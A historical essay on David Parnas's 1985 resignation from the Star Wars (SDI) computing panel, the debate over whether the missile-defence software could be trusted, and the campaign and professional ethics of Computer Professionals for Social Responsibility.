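# David Parnas, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the 1987 Norbert Wiener Award

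## Star Wars, CPSR and Parnas's resignation

In June 1985, the software engineer David Lorge Parnas resigned from a Pentagon advisory panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defence programme better known as "Star Wars". He argued that nobody could write software for it that people would have good reason to trust. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership organisation already campaigning against SDI, gave him a platform and circulated his papers. In 1987 it made him the first winner of its Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, named after the mathematician who founded cybernetics.

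### SDI and its software

President Ronald Reagan announced the programme in a speech on 23 March 1983, calling on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Until then the United States had relied mainly on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. Reagan proposed to stop an attack with sensors and weapons, many of them in space, that would find the missiles after launch and destroy them in flight.

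The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), an office under the Secretary of Defense, ran the work. In mid-1985 it hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing, though Congress was already trimming its requests (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, New York Times). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, puts the actual cost at $22 billion over eight years and cites estimates from the time of $400 billion to $800 billion.

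People disagreed about what all this money was for. Much of the public understood SDI as an automatic shield over the country. Programme managers tried to correct that impression, but according to Finn and DuPont the strategic purpose was still unclear well into Reagan's second term. In the quarrel that followed, Parnas judged SDI against the goal the President had stated, while officials tended to defend it as research.

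Any version of the defence would have needed an enormous amount of computing. Parnas (1985) listed the software's tasks in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The programs would have to warn of an attack, work out where it came from and where it was heading, and calculate each missile's path. They would have to tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to particular sensors and weapons, control those weapons in detail, and check after every shot whether the target had been destroyed. They would also have to coordinate interceptions in all three phases of flight: boost, while the rockets burn; midcourse, while warheads and decoys coast through space; and terminal, as the warheads come down.

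The whole battle might last half an hour. People could not track the missiles and run the response by hand in that time, so the defence could be no better than its battle-management software. Ralston (1988), in *Star Wars*, quotes a report in *Science* of 19 April 1985 that the system might need as many as 100 million lines of error-free code, running on a network capable of a trillion operations a second.

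### How CPSR began

CPSR is slightly older than SDI, so it did not start as a response to it. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, a computer engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), told colleagues over the laboratory's internal network that he was worried about nuclear war and was starting an online discussion group. In his memoir, *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2002) recalls being provoked by "increasingly irresponsible statements" from Alexander Haig, whom he mistakenly describes as Secretary of Defense. Caspar Weinberger held that post, and Haig was Secretary of State.

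Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised air-defence network of the 1950s, so he knew military computing first-hand. Sending the message still took some nerve. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015), he remembered that people at PARC did not discuss politics at work. Some colleagues replied that he had no business raising such things there, and others that the country had to be strong. Those who shared his worry began to talk among themselves, and researchers from nearby Stanford joined them.

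PARC was a fairly safe place to do this. Finn and DuPont write that it was known as a place where computer scientists could work without pressure to apply for Pentagon research money, and its managers neither supported nor threatened the activists. Activists elsewhere faced more serious consequences. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field funded largely by the military.

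The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. SNAC's *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, an entry in an archival database, dates the organisational meeting to June of that year and the incorporation to March 1983, the month of Reagan's speech. CPSR opened an office in Palo Alto and started a newsletter. Its first president, Brian Cantwell Smith, circulated a statement of purpose that singled out computers' growing role in the threat of nuclear war.

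CPSR borrowed its structure from Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' organisation that had campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1960s. The doctors had shown how people could take a moral position while speaking as professionals. CPSR also copied their system of local chapters. Each chapter chose its own projects, while Palo Alto set the national agenda in the early years.

Ornstein came to think that this "may've been a mistake". In the Computer History Museum interview, he pointed out that there are doctors in every town, but computer researchers clustered around Palo Alto, Boston and a few other places, and he wondered who would run a chapter in Montana. CPSR still grew for a while, peaking in 1988–89 at twenty-one chapters and 3,100 paying members, by Finn and DuPont's figures. It closed in 2013 after a long decline.

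CPSR was also constrained by its non-profit status. The guidelines it published when it registered required its main work to be educational and barred it from introducing specific legislation or lobbying for it. A decade later, with a Washington office, it lobbied a good deal, but during the SDI dispute it had to persuade people through talks, articles, a travelling slide show and public debates, so it depended heavily on the credibility of its experts.

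CPSR objected to two programmes from 1983, chiefly because it thought such complex software would fail in ways its designers had not foreseen. One was SDI. The other was the Strategic Computing Initiative, a separate effort by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research-funding arm, to develop artificial intelligence and advanced computing. Its first planned applications were a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots and a system for managing a naval battle group.

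### Doubts before Parnas

The computing case against SDI began before Parnas. By 1984 several studies had indicated that the defence would depend heavily on software and battle management, according to a master's thesis, *Framework for understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' software debates*. But these were matters for specialists, and the scientists the public heard on SDI were more often physicists, including the Nobel laureate Hans Bethe. In *Speaking as scientists*, which compares the two professions, Slayton argues that physicists treated Star Wars as a set of simple systems subject to physical law, whereas computer professionals saw complex systems and asked how people produce them.

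The software problem reached general readers in June 1985, when The Atlantic published "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute" by Jonathan Jacky. The article covered SDI, the state of artificial intelligence and why large programs are unreliable, for readers with no technical background. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later collection of these writings, Jacky says he believes it was the first piece in a popular magazine to explain that computing would be a serious problem for SDI. It appeared before Parnas had commented publicly on SDI. Jacky wrote for CPSR's newsletter that autumn.

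So the argument was already circulating in outline before Parnas resigned. Critics still needed a witness from inside the programme, preferably one nobody could dismiss as a peace campaigner.

### A defence consultant

Parnas was then a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with a secret clearance. He was best known among programmers for "information hiding", the principle of dividing a large program into parts that each contain one design decision, such as how data is stored. Other parts use each part only through a fixed interface, so a programmer can later change the decision without rewriting the rest of the program. The idea underlies modern object-oriented programming, as Wordyard (2007), a writer's weblog, notes.

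He had also worked for the US Navy for about fourteen years. In the January interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) traced this work to 1971, when the Navy asked him to review a new computer design. He thought it "incredibly inept" and joined scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory in trying to get it cancelled. That took several years because contractors and civil servants had tied their careers to the machine. During this effort he became a part-time employee of the laboratory, and in 1978 he began a project to rewrite the navigation and weapon-delivery software of a fighter jet. Mohr identifies the aircraft as the A-7 and adds that Parnas worked full time for the Office of Naval Research from 1980 to 1982.

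This record shaped how people received his criticism of SDI. He could truthfully write that, unlike many academic critics of the programme, he had never objected to defence work or military funding for research. He had more than eight years' experience with real-time software, which must respond within fixed deadlines, for military aircraft, and he regarded SDI as an extreme case of the same kind of problem. The Navy computer episode may be just as telling, as he had already seen a bad project survive because it benefited the people working on it, and had helped to end it.

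### Two months on the panel

In May 1985 SDIO invited Parnas to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management (the SDIO computing panel). In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, a German article on why he would not work on SDI, Parnas (1987) recalled that the programme was presented to him as a way out of the arms race that would end the fear of nuclear weapons. The panel was to identify the computer-science problems preventing an effective defence and, as Parnas (1988) explained in *SDI*, to recommend a research programme to solve them. Members received $1,000 a day. Mohr counted nine members, while the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, published two days later, put the number at ten. Danny Cohen chaired the panel, and its members included Charles Seitz, a computer scientist at Caltech.

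Parnas disliked what he saw at the first meeting. "I could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone," he wrote in his resignation letter, which Finn and DuPont quote. He added that several of the first speakers could not hide their delight at an endless supply of technical challenges. After the meeting, he spent about two weeks writing position papers to organise his thoughts on the problems, and by the end he no longer believed that anyone would solve them.

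Parnas resigned on 28 June in a letter to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management. He enclosed eight short essays, totalling seventeen pages, on why the software would never be trustworthy and why the research under discussion would not change that. "We have no technological magic that will accomplish that," he wrote of Reagan's goal, and he thought the President and the public should know it. He also told Offutt that SDIO could easily find software experts who disagreed with him.

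The New York Times reported the resignation on 12 July. Two days later the Los Angeles Times called it the first known resignation by a scientist hired by SDIO. Parnas told the paper that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. Excerpts from the letter and the essays soon appeared widely in the press in the United States, Canada and Europe. At the end of August, Parnas presented his case at the International Conference on Software Engineering in London.

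### The first replies

Offutt conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current techniques of writing programs would not be reliable enough. But SDI was a research programme, he said, and SDIO had asked Parnas and the others to find new methods. He was also convinced that computer simulation of possible attacks could make testing realistic. The two men largely agreed about the state of the art in 1985 but disagreed about whether research could be expected to improve it enough. Parnas had devoted several of the essays to arguing that it could not.

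The panel members who stayed were more guarded. Seitz told the Los Angeles Times, "I'm not convinced that it's either feasible or infeasible," and called the problems interesting and difficult, with programming only one of them. Others complained that Parnas had been too quick to judge a system that nobody had yet designed. That complaint is fair if his verdict depended on the details of the design, but Parnas thought it did not. His objections applied to any such defence, and the main one was that nobody could test it under realistic conditions before it was needed.

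Outsiders gave rougher answers. By 28 July John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, was drafting a rebuttal, *Computing for SDI* (1985), which opens with what "Parnas and CPSR say". At least one opponent was evidently treating the two as a single party within a month of the resignation. In a further draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy denied that any principle of computer science set a limit on reliable software, and suggested that colleagues had exaggerated the relevance of their expertise to help the anti-SDI cause. The first point needed a technical answer, but the second is hard to reconcile with Parnas's career, since he had no anti-defence cause to help and, as he saw it, a good deal of military work to lose.

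Parnas kept his contracts, which surprised him, though by January 1987 he no longer wanted new ones from the US military. The eight essays appeared in full in the September–October 1985 issue of American Scientist, whose editors hoped to start a scientific discussion of whether the project was feasible. Communications of the ACM, the house journal of the main American computing society, reprinted them in December. CPSR advertised copies of his papers for sale in its newsletter, and in 1986 he wrote an article for it.

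## Could the software be trusted? Parnas and his opponents at the CPSR debate

In the autumn of 1985 CPSR held a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) titled "Star Wars: Can the Computing Requirements Be Met?" Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the negative side. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, who had stayed on the SDIO computing panel after Parnas left it, took the positive. Michael Dertouzos of MIT moderated. Jacky, who attended and reported on the debate for the Fall 1985 issue of CPSR's newsletter, notes that the national press also covered it.

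CPSR's Boston chapter filmed the debate, which ran for about two hours. Bowyer (2002), in *"Star Wars" Revisited*, later turned the recording into a teaching module and reduced the two main speeches to premises and conclusions. On the tape, the audience laughs when Dertouzos, outlining the plans, mentions that the system would maintain "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Bowyer explains that a distributed database is hard to keep consistent when the data change by the second, because many separate computers have to stay in agreement.

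### What Parnas claimed

Parnas argued that people could not know the software would work, which is not quite a claim that it would fail. In his essays, he concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, he said at MIT that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed." He meant the everyday confidence a driver has that the car will start when the key turns.

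His argument began with the specification, the statement of what a program must do. Programmers cannot write software to aim weapons without making assumptions about the targets. Those assumptions determine how the program recognises a missile, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. But the Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys, and could change some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Weizenbaum made the same argument at MIT, and Bowyer thinks it is enough by itself to convince many people.

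The attacker could also damage the defence, so designers would not know which of its computers and communication links would still be working. Parnas had seen systems keep working after losing parts only when past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

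Parnas also raised the problem of testing. He knew of no large software system that anyone had put into service without extensive trials under realistic conditions. For military aircraft, even a minor program change meant ground tests followed by flights that closely imitated combat, and bugs still turned up in battle. A comparable trial of SDI would have required sensor data from a Soviet attack, which nobody had seen.

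Finally, nobody could repair the program while it was in use. Parnas had known the Navy to send programmers to ships by helicopter, and he wrote of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. He believed software became reliable only through such corrections, and a war lasting minutes would leave no time for them.

Parnas expected SDI to be the largest software project ever attempted, and he thought its size would make everything harder, but he told the MIT audience that the argument did not depend on it. McCarthy's point in *Statement on SDI*, that computer science sets no limit on the number of correct lines, therefore does not refute his argument. Parnas could have agreed and still asked how anyone would know that the lines were correct.

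### Why he expected no rescue from research

SDIO consistently answered that research would produce better methods. Parnas replied by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a system described by continuous mathematics, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can avoid surprises by keeping the parts within their normal range. Computer hardware lacks this property, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each kind exhaustively. Software has an enormous number of possible states and very little repetition, so engineers cannot rely on either continuity or exhaustive testing.

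Better programming methods would help, and Parnas had spent years developing them. His rewrite of the Navy's fighter-jet software was planned to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. The project had taught him that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built something similar before. Nobody had built anything like an SDI battle manager, and Parnas wrote that he could not build one himself even with unlimited resources. He did not expect twenty more years of research to change that.

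Parnas had two objections to program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The first was practical: the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and in twenty years he had come across only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure. The second was that a proof is only as good as the specification, and SDI had no specification to trust. Progress in verification could in time remove the first objection but not the second. He said much the same of automatic programming, in which a computer generates the program from a specification.

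Parnas did not expect artificial intelligence to help either. He admired some of the work on problems that had previously required human intelligence, but he found that each solution was specific to its problem. He distrusted "expert systems", whose builders asked specialists for their rules of thumb and encoded them, adding a new rule whenever the old ones failed. Nobody could predict when such a program would go wrong. He also doubted that any person could watch objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads, so in his view SDI had no experts to consult.

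His opponents barely contested this part, and the better arguments for SDI concerned other issues. In 1985 McCarthy had put his hopes in verification, but his notes for a later debate, *sdi debate* (1987), record the view that SDI needed neither AI nor automatic verification, though both might help. The panel told SDIO not to expect a "magic bullet" and doubted that any of these techniques would be enough.

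### The shuttle and the telephone network

At MIT, Cohen cited the space shuttle's software as an example of large, complex software that worked. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the panel's report to SDIO that December, used the same example. According to the report, software errors had delayed launches, but the shuttle had never encountered one in the critical code for ascent and descent.

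Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, whereas the President cannot call Moscow to postpone a nuclear war. In his essays he had mentioned a shuttle flight that failed to start because the computers carried out their steps in an unlucky combination. Such a fault delays a shuttle launch, but in a missile defence it could lose the battle.

The telephone network was a more serious comparison. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) pointed out that AT&T's switching software had 50 million lines, while an earlier Pentagon study had estimated 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI. He added that AT&T's software had worked well from the moment the company turned it on. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at Bell Laboratories, told a Senate subcommittee in December that the network as a whole was more reliable than its components. According to *Scientist Assails 'Star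 Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985), Parnas replied at the same hearing that people use the telephone system all the time and that it has no enemy trying to make it fail. Barry Shein of Boston University described another difference in an online forum, the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985): a caller who is cut off along with 25,000 others can redial, and by then the engineers have switched in a backup.

Bowyer suggested that students sort such comparisons by listing what makes each system hard to design and test, and offered this as a likely result:

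| System | Must respond in real time | Must interpret raw sensor data | Sensing conditions outside its control | Adversary trying to fool it | Adversary controls the starting conditions | Needs coordinated distributed computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone switching | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partially |
| Space shuttle | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
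| Nuclear power plant | Yes | Yes | Partially | No | No | No |
| Fighter jet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partially | No |
| SDI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows why success with another system tells us little about SDI, although its entries are judgements and a row of six yeses does not prove that a system is impossible. A chess program faces a clever opponent, but always from the same opening position. The fighter jet, the system on the list that Parnas knew best, comes closest to SDI, but pilots can fly it repeatedly before a war and programmers can fix what goes wrong.

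### The case for a different architecture

Seitz was undecided in July, but by the time of the debate he had a case that the software was feasible. He quoted the panel's finding that feasibility depended much more on the architecture of the whole defence (how its parts divide the work and communicate) than on programming technique.

The Eastport Study Group met for seventeen days that summer and concluded that the software was within reach of technologies that "could be developed within the next several years." But its members accepted that the software would contain errors, that it could not be tested at full scale short of a war, and that progress in software faced fairly inflexible limits. They thought the designs they had seen from SDIO's contractors were not feasible. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an extra that would cost less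 than five percent of the total.

The panel proposed a loose hierarchy, rather like an army's. Satellites within a few hundred kilometres of one another would form a battle group and combine their sensor readings perhaps every hundredth of a second. The group would send a summary up the hierarchy, where the system might update the wider view every second or so. Commanders at the top would keep control of weapons release. The scheme works because missiles move slowly compared with radio signals, so the greater the distances, the more time there is to coordinate.

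This arrangement would waste some ammunition, because satellites choosing targets on their own would sometimes shoot at the same missile. The panel estimated from preliminary simulations that they would need about 20 percent more shots than they would with perfect coordination. Its members thought simpler software was worth the extra weapons. Cohen seems to have had a similar idea at MIT when he suggested making the software's size "an asset rather than a liability."

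The larger gain was in testing. If each group could act independently, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already judged its nuclear missiles this way. If sixteen of twenty test missiles hit their targets, planners expect a similar share of the whole force to do so, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. Engineers could also feed simulated attacks to the satellites in orbit and watch how the software responded.

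Bowyer, admitting some simplification, summed up the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judged that Seitz had not refuted Parnas. That may be fair to Seitz's speech, but it understates the case in the panel's report, where testability is one of the main reasons for choosing the architecture. The dispute then depends on whether the parts of the defence would really be independent.

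### Would the parts fail separately?

Parnas gave his answer in public twice that December. On the 3rd he told the Senate subcommittee that his criticisms applied to decentralised designs as well as centralised ones. On the 19th he debated another member of the panel, his former student Richard Lipton of Princeton, at Stanford. Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the centralised designs and went further than the panel, proposing no overall battle-management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers, and any contact between satellites would be only advisory. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton joked that even the KGB could write one version.

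Dave Caulkins of CPSR described the exchange in the Arms-Discussion Digest, warning that his account was not free from bias. Parnas replied that a collection of satellites is still a system, whatever one calls it. The defence would need all the information it could get, so the satellites would have to interact. He also attacked the idea that several layers of defence would make up for one another's mistakes. He argued that this holds only if the layers fail independently, and nobody had shown that they would.

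Suppose that three layers of defense each stop nine warheads in ten, and that the Soviet Union launches the 9,000 warheads it was then thought to have. About nine get through if the layers fail independently, but 900 get through if any warhead that gets past one layer gets past them all.

Parnas has the stronger argument here. The panel's comparison with offensive missiles covers failures that spread from one unit to another, and its architecture would have kept many of those from spreading. But satellites can also fail together without affecting one another, if they all rely on the same mistaken idea of what a Soviet decoy looks like. Having several companies write the software protects against one company's bugs, but much less against bad intelligence that all of them share. The Eastport Study Group acknowledged a related weakness. Some coordination would still be needed, such as deciding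 which warheads to attack in midcourse so that no one area faced too many at the end. The group thought this would be hard to test directly and expected to rely on simulation, but whoever wrote the simulation would have to guess what the attack would look like.

### Could an imperfect defence still deter?

Many supporters of SDI did not think it had to be trustworthy in Parnas's sense. "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect," McCarthy wrote in *Computing for SDI*. He added that the attacker's devices for getting past the defence would also depend on hard-to-debug software. His *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, written in September 1985, called complete protection great and partial protection good. Weizenbaum had objected that SDI was a technological solution to a moral problem. McCarthy answered that moral progress was so slow that almost the only moral problems people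 had even partly solved were those they could turn into technological ones.

The panel also aimed for less than a perfect defence. It expected early deployments to stop enough warheads to make the Soviet Union less certain of a successful attack, with a stronger defence to follow between 2000 and 2010. Bowyer notes that Seitz stressed Reagan's order, in his speech, for a research programme to begin to eliminate the threat, rather than the President's larger goal.

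Parnas had a reply, which Caulkins recorded at Stanford. Americans who could not trust the defence would ignore it and go on relying on nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union would have to assume that it worked and plan accordingly, which would be bad for the United States. This is a serious argument, but it concerns strategy, and expertise in software does not settle it. The argument also does not show that a defence that stopped some warheads would be useless in an attack.

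Parnas warned the senators of "catastrophic" software failure, in which the defence might stop very little. People who defend partial protection usually imagine that errors would let a few extra warheads through. James Ionson of SDIO said that the programs only had to tolerate faults, and that if this took another million lines of code, "then so be it." If Parnas was right, the defenders could not count on even partial protection, though an attacker might still be deterred by not knowing whether the software would fail.

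Bowyer distinguishes between whether anyone can build trustworthy software for SDI and whether the attempt is worthwhile. Some admirers of Reagan later argued that the Soviet effort to respond to SDI helped bring down the Soviet Union, which could be true even if the defence would never have worked. In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, argued that even a system that did not work properly would make an adversary hesitate. An official who argues this way largely concedes Parnas's technical point and defends the project on other grounds.

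By then the threat had also changed. Planners were thinking of a handful of warheads from a hostile small state or an accidental launch, rather than the tens of thousands that SDI had faced. Bowyer noted that most people find a defence against the smaller threat more plausible, which is awkward for anyone who accepts an argument "in principle". He suggested that they imagine building in a large margin of safety. Such a margin would supply the spare capacity that Parnas had found missing from SDI, but the designers would still not know what the enemy's decoys looked like.

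A dispute over the contractor TRW illustrates the difficulty. The engineer Nira Schwartz alleged that the company had overstated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. Bowyer recounts that a team reviewing the allegations found the programs well designed and working properly, provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

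## Where Parnas and CPSR agreed and where they differed

Parnas and CPSR both thought that nobody should trust SDI's software, so McCarthy had some reason to treat them as a single party in *Computing for SDI*. But CPSR's founders started from a fear of nuclear war and looked for something that computer professionals in particular could say about it. Parnas did not object to defence work. He reached a technical conclusion about one programme and then had to decide what he owed the public.

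### How CPSR chose its argument

CPSR's founding statement was openly moral. Its members deplored the use of their knowledge and skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril," in the words Finn and DuPont quote. It was less clear what they should say in public. In August 1982 several of them were discussing why Physicians for Social Responsibility had been so effective, and whether "purely" technical expertise could serve political ends.

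Lucy Suchman, a PARC anthropologist who co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, often led these conversations. They were sometimes about whether CPSR should oppose military computing because it was wrong or only because it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, especially about the limits of computing. An early CPSR advertisement in the San Jose Mercury News made this kind of argument, warning that computer failure or human error "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war."

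The first newsletter suggests a working compromise. In it, Suchman and her co-director John Larson described local meetings as a place to discuss "the underlying morality of technologies designed for global warfare," while in public members would comment specifically on the role of computers in nuclear weapons and strategy.

Keeping to computing had clear advantages for CPSR. Members did not need to share a political outlook, and Finn and DuPont's interviews suggest that they seldom discussed party politics. Questioning whether the machines would work also set CPSR apart from the many groups that already questioned the ethics of the arms race. Its members took some risk with their own jobs and contracts by doing this, which made them easier to believe. The drawback is that people who object to a weapon only because it will fail have no grounds for opposing one that works.

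Ornstein, Smith and Suchman combined the two kinds of argument in a 1984 article on the Strategic Computing Initiative for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their engineering claim was that artificial intelligence systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations." They regarded this as a fundamental limit on reliability, which they did not expect later versions to fix. They therefore opposed letting such systems make decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence."

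That conclusion also depends on a moral premise, roughly that nobody should accept an unknown chance of catastrophe in exchange for a faster decision. Few people would dispute that premise about nuclear war. An opponent could still answer that people also act inappropriately in unanticipated situations, especially with only minutes to decide, and that the fair comparison is between people and computers. The argument is also much narrower than a case against all military AI. It is a strong objection to a computer that could launch missiles, but a weaker one to the programme's self-driving vehicle.

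### What Parnas thought a professional owed

As early as his resignation letter, which The New York Times (1985) quoted, Parnas called it "our duty, as scientists and engineers" to tell the President that they could not do what he had asked. But he kept politics out of the eight essays he enclosed with the letter. He turned to the ethics in "SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility", which Abacus magazine published in the winter of 1987. Editors later reprinted it in several collections, including one on engineering ethics.

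Stanford's *Obligations*, a teaching page with a muddled account of Parnas's role on the panel, summarizes his view of professional duty in three rules: professionals are responsible for their own actions, cannot ignore moral or ethical standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem, not just making their superiors happy.

The rule about real problems counts most heavily against SDI. As Parnas understood it, the problem was to free people from the fear of nuclear weapons. SDIO had asked its panel for something much easier, a programme of research in computing. A member could have supplied that and collected the daily fee without bringing the President's goal any closer. Parnas thought doing so would have made him a party to misleading the public. In April 1986 he put it more bluntly in an article for the German magazine Stern titled, in translation, "Why SDI Is Fraud".

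The Stanford page also summarises the code of conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which asked members to act faithfully for their employers and clients and to consider the general welfare of mankind. The summary doesn't rank these duties for cases where they conflict. Parnas did rank them, holding that an adviser who thinks a client's project is impossible should say so, and should tell the public if the client carries on regardless.

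Someone who thought SDI both feasible and useful could accept all three rules and conclude that he ought to help build it. Under the rules, the people at fault are those who agreed with Parnas in private but took the money anyway. In 1987 a University of California publication printed Parnas's view of professional responsibility beside an opposing one by Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman. The case for SDI rested on defence, and the case against it on the danger of destabilisation.

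### The money

Parnas believed that there were many such people. In his January 1987 interview with Peace Magazine, he described scientists who knew that the SDI of Reagan's speech was not real and who repeatedly told him, "but it is good for my laboratory." Old friends wrote to him suggesting that any way of getting more research money was legitimate. He thought they could say this without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

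Parnas thought the whole defence establishment had the same habits. SDIO's officers saw their job as getting more funds for SDI, and left it to some higher authority to decide what was best for peace and security. Companies kept assigning excellent researchers to write proposals for contracts they would never work on. He rated the Naval Research Laboratory among the best parts of the system, but said that even there people talked only about narrow technical questions or how to gain control of other organisations' funds.

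This is one man's account of private conversations, and he named nobody. Ornstein also remembered computer scientists who "climbed on the bandwagon" for the money and the engineering problems, though he was hardly more neutral than Parnas. Even if both were right about people's motives, a financial interest does not make an argument wrong, though it is a reason to check it. The Eastport Study Group told SDIO that its contractors' designs were not feasible, which a panel that only wanted to please its sponsor would be unlikely to do.

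The better defence of taking the money was that it would pay for useful research even if no one built a shield. Supporters of the Strategic Computing Initiative, including some of CPSR's neighbours at PARC, hoped that it would reshape computer science for generations. Commander Offutt's reply that SDI was a research programme supports the same defence, since people can honestly investigate whether something is possible without believing that it is.

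In the last of his eight essays, Parnas concluded that SDIO was not an efficient way to fund worthwhile research. Good research would have uses far beyond missile defence, so it did not need a missile-defence office to select and manage it. His charge of fraud does not depend on this argument, because the President had promised the public a defence against missiles, and useful by-products would not make that promise any more honest.

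I find it hard to see how either side could win this argument outright, because it depends on what each scientist believed.

Seitz, who called himself undecided in July 1985, could take SDI money with a clear conscience, but a scientist who had already decided that the shield was impossible could do so only if he told his funders.

CPSR objected more broadly to military money. Its members did not want military thinking to direct the work of computer professionals, and the scale of Strategic Computing, which attracted the program's supporters, worried them. Parnas had no such objection in 1985. He later turned against US military contracts because he did not see the US military as a force for security in the world, but he would still consider work that made smaller countries such as Canada safer.

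In late 1985, eight people in Berkeley's computer science division signed a petition pledging neither to seek nor to accept money from SDIO. The petition, reproduced in *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, called SDI "technically dubious and politically unwise." The signers, who included the prominent theorists Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, argued that a defence good enough to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, and that a more limited one would speed up the arms race. The arms race argument let them answer supporters of partial protection, which they could not fully do on technical grounds alone.

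Scientists on other campuses circulated similar petitions, and organisers later merged several into one. By October 1986 they reported nearly 7,000 signatures from faculty members and graduate students, including nearly 60 percent of the combined faculties of twenty leading physics departments. Many signers may never have had a realistic chance of SDI money, so the total is a poor measure of how much they gave up, but it does show that refusing the money was respectable in the best departments.

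### Weapons

Parnas told Peace Magazine that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, because they inevitably harm innocent people. He did not rule out other weapons. He thought force was legitimate only against those who use or threaten it to impose their will, and he considered it progress when weapons became more accurate and more limited in their effects. Ideally, he thought, an international police force would control such weapons. He explained that he kept no gun at home because he trusted the police to protect him.

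Parnas admitted that this might seem inconsistent, and offered a hypothetical case. If a superpower were about to destroy Japanese cities to end economic competition, and he could develop a weapon to stop it without hurting innocent people, he said he could not refuse, and he doubted that most people could. The example shows that refusing all weapons work can also harm innocent people. It does not explain how an engineer could keep a precise weapon out of the wrong hands, which is a serious gap because Parnas expected the US military to misuse even reasonable weapons.

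CPSR's position was closer to this than its reputation might suggest. Its founding statement deplored weapons that added more to the common peril than to security, which leaves room for weapons that add more to security. Some members had anti-war roots and would have gone further, but CPSR did not require its members to agree. Finn and DuPont write that Parnas did not share all of CPSR's objections to computing in nuclear weapons research. By 1987 Parnas and CPSR differed little on nuclear weapons themselves. They differed more clearly over computers in other weapons, which CPSR tended to see as new sources of failure. Parnas, who had spent years on a fighter jet's weapon-delivery software, also saw them as a way to spare bystanders.

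### Taking the case to the public

CPSR's campaign relied on volunteers who could explain computing to people outside the field. It arranged debates such as the one at MIT, sold copies of Parnas's papers, and ran a speakers' bureau. The bureau's 1987 training packet described SDI as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. That description linked SDI to CPSR's original fear of accidental war, since an armed system could open fire on a false alarm. Speakers were also to warn that an unexpected form of attack might defeat the system.

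Steve Berlin of the Boston chapter worked on a slide and audio show about computers in war that toured the country. He thought public enthusiasm for computers made it easier to win support for SDI. Time magazine had even put the computer on its cover in place of a man of the year. Berlin also objected that the government had developed the programme without consulting Congress or its own advisers on foreign policy and arms control. This objection was political, so CPSR's speakers evidently did not always keep to Smith's technical arguments.

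Parnas wrote the seventh chapter of the campaign's main book, *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?* (1987), which David Bellin edited with Gary Chapman, CPSR's executive director. The chapter is about the limits of confidence in computerised weapons. In 1988 a CPSR study group examined the National Test Bed, the computer network on which SDIO planned to simulate the defence. Finn and DuPont cite the group's study for the view that developing SDI would be largely guesswork. The test bed was a well-chosen target because Offutt and the Eastport Study Group had both relied on simulation to answer the objection about testing.

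Parnas had doubts about this kind of campaigning, although he did not single out CPSR. He told Peace Magazine that the peace movement "just talks to and congratulates itself." He said that a march in Vancouver started with 60,000 people and ended with 60,000. If each had spent the day talking to somebody who did not go to marches, he said, there might have been 120,000 votes for disarmament. He was equally unimpressed by a scientists' peace conference in Hamburg. Its organiser was pleased to have drawn 3,000 people, but Parnas saw few new ideas and no new converts.

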